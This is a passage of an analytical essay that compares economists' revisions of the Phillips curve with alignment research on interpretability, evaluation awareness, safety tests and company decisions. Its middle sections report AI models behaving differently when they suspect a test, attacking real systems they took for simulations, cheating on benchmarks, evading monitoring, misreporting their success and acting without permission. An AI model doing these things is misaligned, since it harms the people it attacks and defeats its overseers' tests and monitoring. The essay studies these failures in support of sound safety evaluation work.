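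Economists changed their estimates mainly because new inflation figures came in every month, while interpretability researchers changed theirs mainly because they had better tools, including causal tests and AI agents that can study neurons in bulk. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent of the inflation figures because, as Smith and colleagues noted about autoencoders, nobody has a list of a model's true features to check against. A dispute over whether each neuron represents one concept can therefore turn into a dispute over what counts as one concept.

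The question is not settled. The evidence is fairly strong that neurons are more readable than researchers believed in 2023, since groups at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic reached that conclusion by different methods. The claim that nearly all neurons have a single function rests mostly on Goodfire's own audits, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

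## Do safety tests still hold when the AI system knows it is being tested?

Before a developer releases an AI model, testers put it in situations where it could cause harm and count how often it does. The count is useful only if the model will behave in use much as it did in the test. That assumption has become harder to defend because models now often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, warns that models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test.

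In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports findings from its tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

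Evaluation awareness has risen quickly. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about earlier models, recalls one that mentioned a possible test in perhaps 1 or 2 percent of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. These figures come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of the increase. A model that mentions a possible test may also behave as it would have anyway, so the 96 percent figure does not by itself show that the test result was wrong.

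### Lucas, Goodhart and performative prediction

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of runs when it takes the situation for real use, and in 1 percent when it suspects a test. Let a be the share of test runs in which it suspects one:

measured rate (%) = a × 1 + (1 − a) × 10

If the model never suspects a test, testers measure a rate of 10 percent, the same as in actual use. If it suspects a test half the time, they measure 5.5 percent. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, they measure about 1.4 percent and may think the model has become much safer, though the rate in actual use is still 10 percent.

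This is much like the failure that the Lucas critique describes. The rate measured in tests was a good guide to the rate in use while models could not recognise tests, but it stops being one when they can.

The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, stated a more general version in 1975. The Bank had found what looked like a stable relation between interest rates and the amount of money people held, but the relation broke down when the Bank tried to use it to control the money supply. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control, which economists now call Goodhart's law.

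Developers put pressure on safety tests when they train and select models partly by their test results. Goodhart's law can apply even if no model recognises that it is being tested. A developer who tries twenty versions and releases the one with the best score will tend to pick a version whose score was raised by chance, so the score will overstate its safety. Evaluation awareness makes this worse, because training can also teach a model to behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

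Juan Perdomo and three colleagues at Berkeley made the general idea precise in 2020, in work on what they called performative prediction. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the simplest case,

average outcome = c × prediction + d

This has the same form as the Phillips curve equation, with the prediction in place of expected inflation. It also behaves the same way if a forecaster keeps replacing the prediction with the latest outcome. When c is between 0 and 1, the prediction settles at a value that is correct given its own effect on the outcome. Perdomo and his colleagues proved more generally that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions.

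Testers are in a similar position when they replace tests that models have learned to recognise. The results can settle close to the models' real behaviour if each new set of tests changes the next models only a little, but replacing the tests will not be enough if each set makes later models much better at spotting them. It is unclear which case applies.

The comparison with economics is limited because training alone can produce a model's response, without a motive like the one workers have. Workers who expect inflation ask for higher wages because they would otherwise lose money. In the study of OpenAI's o3 model that the talk describes, some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. Lucas's critics could ask whether people had a reason to change their behaviour, but testers have to ask what the training rewarded. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026)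 examines this by comparing versions of an open model saved at four stages of training.

AI researchers also have tools that economists lack. Economists could not rerun 1967 with a different central bank, but a developer can restart a model from any point in a test, change one fact, repeat the run many times, and measure the model's internal activity. However, the model may recognise that these reruns are also tests.

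### Real systems taken for simulations

In 2026 some models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. In September Anthropic assessed four such incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In seven runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

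The models treated the evidence differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the internet and stopped when it learned otherwise, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic reran the model with clearer evidence, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

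In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. About six weeks later it withdrew that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It instead blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. People disagree about how to classify such cases. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that they could be serious alignment failures, depending on the details.

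UK AISI discovered a separate incident on 28 July, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. That is 21 percent of Mythos 5's runs, compared with about 1 percent of the other models' runs combined.

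Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the UK AISI incident as a simulation. They stopped Mythos 5 just before the attack and edited the summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also told it explicitly not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

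Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. Still, the result is good evidence that asking a model about a situation is a poor substitute for watching what it does there.

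A model that misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is at stake will look more dangerous in tests than it is in use, provided it can reliably tell a simulation from the real world. In these incidents, the models either could not tell the two apart or did not act on the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

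### How much does awareness change behaviour?

Anthropic also built a simulated version of its Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement, and it found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to real use.

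Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that awareness of being tested explains part of the improvement in a still newer model, Opus 5.5. Its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, and when this happened, the model generally did not attack. Training may also have contributed, but any improvement that depends on recognising a test may disappear in real use.

The most direct way to separate the two is to change only what the model is told about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat, adding a single sentence stating that the task belonged to a benchmark for measuring agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the sentence and 7 percent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent.

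A fall of 27 points is large, but it comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The other results support the same conclusion. On a set of tasks built as traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary task with weak scoring, and peralice has the impression that the two models lie and exploit weak scoring about equally often. If that is right, Fable 5.2's low rate on the traps is weak evidence of how honest it is elsewhere.

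In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models succeeding less often in tests than on similar decisions in real use. The decisions came up during long tasks, when an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to choose what to do. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was for.

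The researchers then varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Naming the objective had a substantial effect, and correct and incorrect objectives moved the success rate in opposite directions. This may explain why the sentence about the benchmark had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since it also described what the benchmark measured. The finding that agents do better in use than in tests is convenient for OpenAI, and outsiders cannot easily check the production data. The experiment is more convincing than the comparison of tests with real use, because the researchers changed only what they told the models.

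Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 leaves the size of the effect open. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the assessment's main figure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each record from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of records, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

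Anthropic acknowledges that this affects its confidence in the model's safety. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, according to the company, the model's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because it often suspects it is being tested. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because 43 percent could mean many trivial differences or a few that matter a lot.

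The effect of awareness is also harder to estimate when awareness is high. At 96 percent, only 4 of 100 runs are ones where the model did not raise the possibility of a test, and those 4 may be unusual in other ways.

### What evaluators changed

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. UK AISI extended Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing framework, with a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios of this kind to check whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell tests from real use. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* reports that models did little better than chance at distinguishing the tool's records from real ones. In paired comparisons, they judged the tool's records less test-like than ordinary Petri's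 74 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

Later models are more likely to recognise a simulation. When Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the July incident, they left out their results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the conclusions.

Another response is to look inside the model. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that a Mythos model has shown test-aware behaviour with no trace of it in its written reasoning, so counting suspicious remarks is not enough. The researchers behind *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* use linear probes on six open models to find a direction in the internal activity that goes with being in a test. They then add a multiple of it while the model runs:

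new activity = old activity + α × direction

A positive α strengthens the model's internal representation of being tested and a negative α weakens it, so researchers can see whether behaviour changes while the task stays the same. No economist could weaken a worker's expectations this way. But the doubts about interpretability apply here too. If the direction also represents something else, such as caution, a change in behaviour might have little to do with awareness of being tested.

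Evaluators can also study real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and production. Data from real use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but evaluators get them only after the model is in use, and the data include only the misbehaviour that someone detects.

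Detection is also becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技, in the least protected of their simulated environments, Mythos 5.2 left the permitted area without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 percent of runs, which the 45 percent figure excludes, so it left without setting off an alarm in about 16 percent of all runs.

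The incidents changed procedure faster than theory. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in August. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them, and was resuming most of its work. Anthropic set new requirements for outside partners and gave METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records for similar cases and found no others as serious. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, so it added an exercise with no permitted solution.

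Some of these precautions make the original problem worse. A test that isn't connected to real systems is much safer, but a capable model may recognise it more easily. UK AISI accepted this drawback when it tested GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outside targets more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. So a simulated test can still expose bad behaviour in a model that often recognises simulations, but a good result from such a model would be much weaker evidence that it is safe.

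## What can alignment researchers take from the economists' experience?

The Phillips curve episode suggests several habits that might help alignment researchers notice a bad assumption sooner. But economists could take for granted some things that alignment researchers can't, so each habit needs checking against the differences between the two fields.

### What is different about AI

Economists on every side used the same decades of public data, so anyone who doubted Gordon's estimate of the expectations coefficient c could re-run his equation. By contrast, much of the best evidence about AI systems belongs to the companies that sell them. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders learn how those models behave mainly from what the companies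 publish and what their staff tell reporters.

AI systems also change faster than economies do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in 2026 OpenAI called its original safety framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, though most of the framework dated only from December 2023. Some AI failures might also leave nobody able to try again, whereas countries can recover from inflation. Volcker's disinflation was painful, but he could still carry it out almost fifteen years after the trouble began.

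Economists also argued within a shared framework, since both sides could write down the same equation and dispute one number in it. Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field has such a framework. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) says he had hoped the field would settle on one and then progress much faster, but that this hope is "basically dead". Others doubt that the field can settle on one through experiments, as physicists do, because researchers with rival approaches often disagree only about systems that nobody has built yet. This is a strong objection to treating the whole field like macroeconomics. It matters less for the two assumptions examined earlier, because researchers can study neurons and safety tests in models that already exist.

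### Saying in advance what would count against you

Friedman never said how low the natural rate might be, which made his prediction harder to test than it needed to be. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tried to get people who disagree about AI to make predictions that are easier to test. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover, and 11 who were skeptical. The worried group were experts in the subject, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

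Their views hardly moved. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the problem. One of the best questions they identified was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They could expect the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 percent, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

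An example based on the Institute's figures shows why even a good question may do so little. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of a reassuring result that would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent. If the result does not come, her estimate has to rise to 29.7 percent, because the two possibilities must average out to what she believes now:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

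The reassuring result would move her by almost 19 points, but she thinks it is unlikely. The likelier result would move her by less than 5. If one question were likely to settle a dispute like this, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

Full agreement may be too much to expect from such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

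Accuracy about the near future may also be a poor guide to who is right about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute had held a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved and their views on long-run risk. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. It reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by then at only 2.3 percent, and experts at 8.6 percent.

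So stating a test in advance is unlikely to settle how dangerous AI is, but it can work for a narrower assumption. A researcher who trusts safety tests could say in advance how large a gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use would change her mind. This lesson is stronger for AI because the field moves fast enough that such a prediction can be checked within months, whereas Friedman allowed a couple of decades for full adjustment. The lesson is weaker for failures that can't be undone, because the decisive evidence would arrive too late. Researchers would have to agree on earlier warning signs, and the 2023 study suggests how hard that is.

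### Repeating the same measurement

Gordon's most useful exercise was probably also his simplest. He ran one wage equation on longer and longer samples, and his estimate of c rose from 0.4 to almost 0.8. METR keeps a comparable series on what AI can do. It measures the length of software tasks that a model completes with 80 percent success, counted in hours of work by a human expert. The best figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and just over 3 hours on 8 May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

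Researchers can also track the same people's opinions over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 264 people who rated how important AI would be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. On the scale they used, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average went from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and 74 percent of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. Surveying the same people matters because, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out, an average can shift just because different people replied. That essay follows named forecasters instead, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who shifted to later dates for human-level AI during 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026.

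The panel also predicted when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates may well be too late. The panel's median forecasts for METR's longest time horizon at the end of 2026 were about 3.5 hours, and the Mythos preview had nearly reached that before the survey closed.

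None of these series measures whether models behave well. The AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published how its perplexity scores have changed over time, but perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is also a capability. A long series on honesty or rule-breaking is harder to maintain because models learn to recognise old tests.

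Statisticians face a similar problem with price indexes when products change, and one solution is to price the old and new products in the same month. Testers could likewise run an old test and its replacement on the same models before retiring the old one, though this works only if the models don't recognise both. Rapid change makes a consistent series harder to maintain but more valuable. On balance it strengthens the lesson, because without some overlap nobody can tell whether the models or the tests changed. The companies' control of the evidence is another obstacle, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting.

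### Finding what a test takes for granted

The early regressions found a low c partly because they assumed that people always forecast inflation by the same rule. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) looked for assumptions of this kind in tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers think of ways a model could cause harm, design simpler proxy tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If the model can't, they conclude that it is probably safe to release.

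That conclusion assumes that the testers thought of every route to harm and got the model to perform at its best. It also assumes that any model that can do the dangerous task can do the proxy task. But a model that can't write new malicious software might still break into a company by guessing passwords.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend these assumptions about misuse, because testers can try to match what malicious people know. They see no clear way to defend them for a model acting on its own, which could find ways to cause harm that no human has thought of or deliberately underperform in the test. Plans for future models also assume that warning signs will appear well before the danger, which Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can currently justify robustly. They want regulation to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts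 review them, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

Part of this has happened. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit new Californian and European rules. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). It said OpenAI is still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in fields such as aviation. On documentation, this is fairly close to the 2024 proposal, but it is much less strict about what happens when a developer can't justify an assumption.

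The main difficulty with the proposal is that, taken literally, it would stop frontier development now, because by its own account several of the assumptions can't be justified. Some people would welcome that, but a regulator who did not want to stop everything would be tempted to accept weak justifications. Written caveats also have a poor record. Samuelson and Solow wrote careful ones, and the government's economists left most of them out. Gordon stated his rule for expectations openly, but Sargent had to explain why it ruined the test.

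Outside review is therefore probably more useful than the list itself. This lesson applies to alignment research better than most, because people who can't see a company's data can still check its reasoning, and because an unexamined assumption is more dangerous when the failure it causes might be permanent.

### Paying people to disagree

For years, the St. Louis and Minneapolis Reserve Banks employed economists who disagreed with Washington. Wentworth thinks that money and attention in alignment research instead favour people who choose easier problems. In his example, Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is making no progress, and leaves. Bob picks an easier problem and produces results, so funders keep paying him whether or not the results matter. Wentworth describes a similar selection inside companies, where a chief executive who wants to build powerful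 AI quickly will adopt whichever theory of safety is most compatible with that goal. He recommends recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a mostly separate community.

Two later reviews, posted with *The Field of AI Alignment*, disagree about its value. The hostile review says that much of what Wentworth complains about is sensible work on problems that researchers can make progress on. It adds that he is wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme, and that most work in any field is poor. But it agrees that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. The favourable review calls his account of recruitment insightful but questions whether researchers always need to aim directly at the central problem.

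Wentworth says he mostly takes it as given that researchers are working on the wrong things, so his essay is not evidence for that claim. His argument about selection is more convincing, and the Brookings panel is a partial precedent for it. The panel rewarded economists for producing new estimates of c quickly, but was poor at asking whether the estimates meant anything. His plan for a separate community also has a precedent in the Minneapolis group, which saw a flaw in its own model that others had missed, and then grew far too sure of the replacement.

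Critics of AI companies need access as well as money. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, outsiders could read the report, and one who writes as titotal published a full explanation of an error in how the report framed a survey question. The Institute then revised the report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Few people outside an AI company could check its claims about an unreleased model in the same way.

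This strengthens the case for independent critics, especially those to whom companies must give access. But the case is weaker when a field moves as fast as AI, because the St. Louis economists had about twenty years to gain a hearing. Funders also have no reliable way to tell a neglected insight from a mistake, particularly when the work may produce no results they can assess for years.

### Failures, compromises and replacements

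The Brookings panel made Gordon explain his failed forecasts to the people who had heard them. Google DeepMind's researchers did something similar when they published their disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The Forecasting Research Institute also reported openly that individual forecasters in its tournament had failed to beat a rule that assumes no change.

There are good reasons to keep some failures private. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for information that would show attackers a new method. Published tests may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise them. And a company that reports more failures than its rivals may look less safe when it has only searched harder. Commercial interest makes publication more important in AI than it was in economics, but it also makes companies less likely to publish voluntarily. Common reporting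 rules would remove much of the disadvantage of reporting failures honestly.

Economists might have made better sense of the 2010s if they had kept Gordon's 1972 compromise, in which the long-run tradeoff exists only at low inflation. Linsefors holds a comparable middle position on neural networks, accepting superposition in the stream of numbers that connects the layers but not in the neurons. The usual objection to a compromise is that its extra adjustable parts let it fit almost anything. Another problem with AI is that developers are unlikely to go back to building the systems of 2023, whereas low inflation did return and made an old model of it useful again. Keeping compromise theories still takes little effort, provided that someone also keeps the old systems and tests, but the case for doing so is weaker in AI than in economics.

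Alignment researchers, like economists, can expect the replacement for a failed model to be oversold. Lucas's followers promised nearly painless disinflation, and central banks adopted money targets that soon failed. Interpretability researchers gave up on neurons for sparse autoencoders, were disappointed, and may now be expecting too much of neurons. The lesson is stronger in AI because companies that sell AI or tools for inspecting it have an extra reason to exaggerate. But expecting exaggeration can become an excuse for changing nothing, even though the natural rate model was oversold and was still much better than a fixed tradeoff.

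### Recording what companies do as well as what researchers believe

American officials accepted the natural rate framework by about 1970 but did not bring inflation down for good until Volcker ran the Federal Reserve. To see whether AI companies are similarly slow to act on what they believe, someone has to record their beliefs and decisions separately.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was more capable than earlier ones but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about pushing ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The week before, the company had paused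 training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

Researchers raised a concern and OpenAI acted before the release, far faster than the Federal Reserve did in the 1970s. But the decision was also easier than disinflation. OpenAI gave up one product and turned to making future models safer, and it expects those models to be even more capable. Comparing the model with its predecessor can give a useful warning, but it can't show that the predecessor was safe.

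Two months later, Mills described a wider gap. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. Staff told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

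Anonymous sources can't show what share of employees hold these views, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, the report makes it harder to treat a company's public position as the view of the people who test its models.

A company can also believe that a model is risky and go ahead because of its competitors. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI now wants developers to adopt shared limits, arguing that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. If competition is the obstacle, more evidence of danger may change what researchers believe without changing what companies do. Cogley and Sargent's imaginary central bank similarly kept inflation high even though it was nearly certain of the right model.

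A useful record would cover training and internal use as well as release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." News reports of the Astra decision differed. Beaumont called it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, said that OpenAI would not release the model.

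Publishing staff beliefs may lead people to copy one another. In the 2023 study, both groups said that a change of mind among their peers would be highly informative. The Institute thinks this is mostly because they would take it as a sign of new evidence, but it is a good sign only if the peers have looked at the evidence themselves. Surveys that collect each person's answer before showing anyone the results would reduce copying.

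The differences between AI and economics strengthen this lesson more than any other. The minutes of the Federal Reserve's meetings eventually became public, so historians could compare what officials said with what they did, and inflation could still be brought down after the years of waiting. Outsiders have no right to see an AI company's internal debates, and even a few years may be too long to wait for them.

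Beliefs about risk also don't reliably predict which policies people want. One of the skeptics in the 2023 study wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying is 1 percent or 25 percent.
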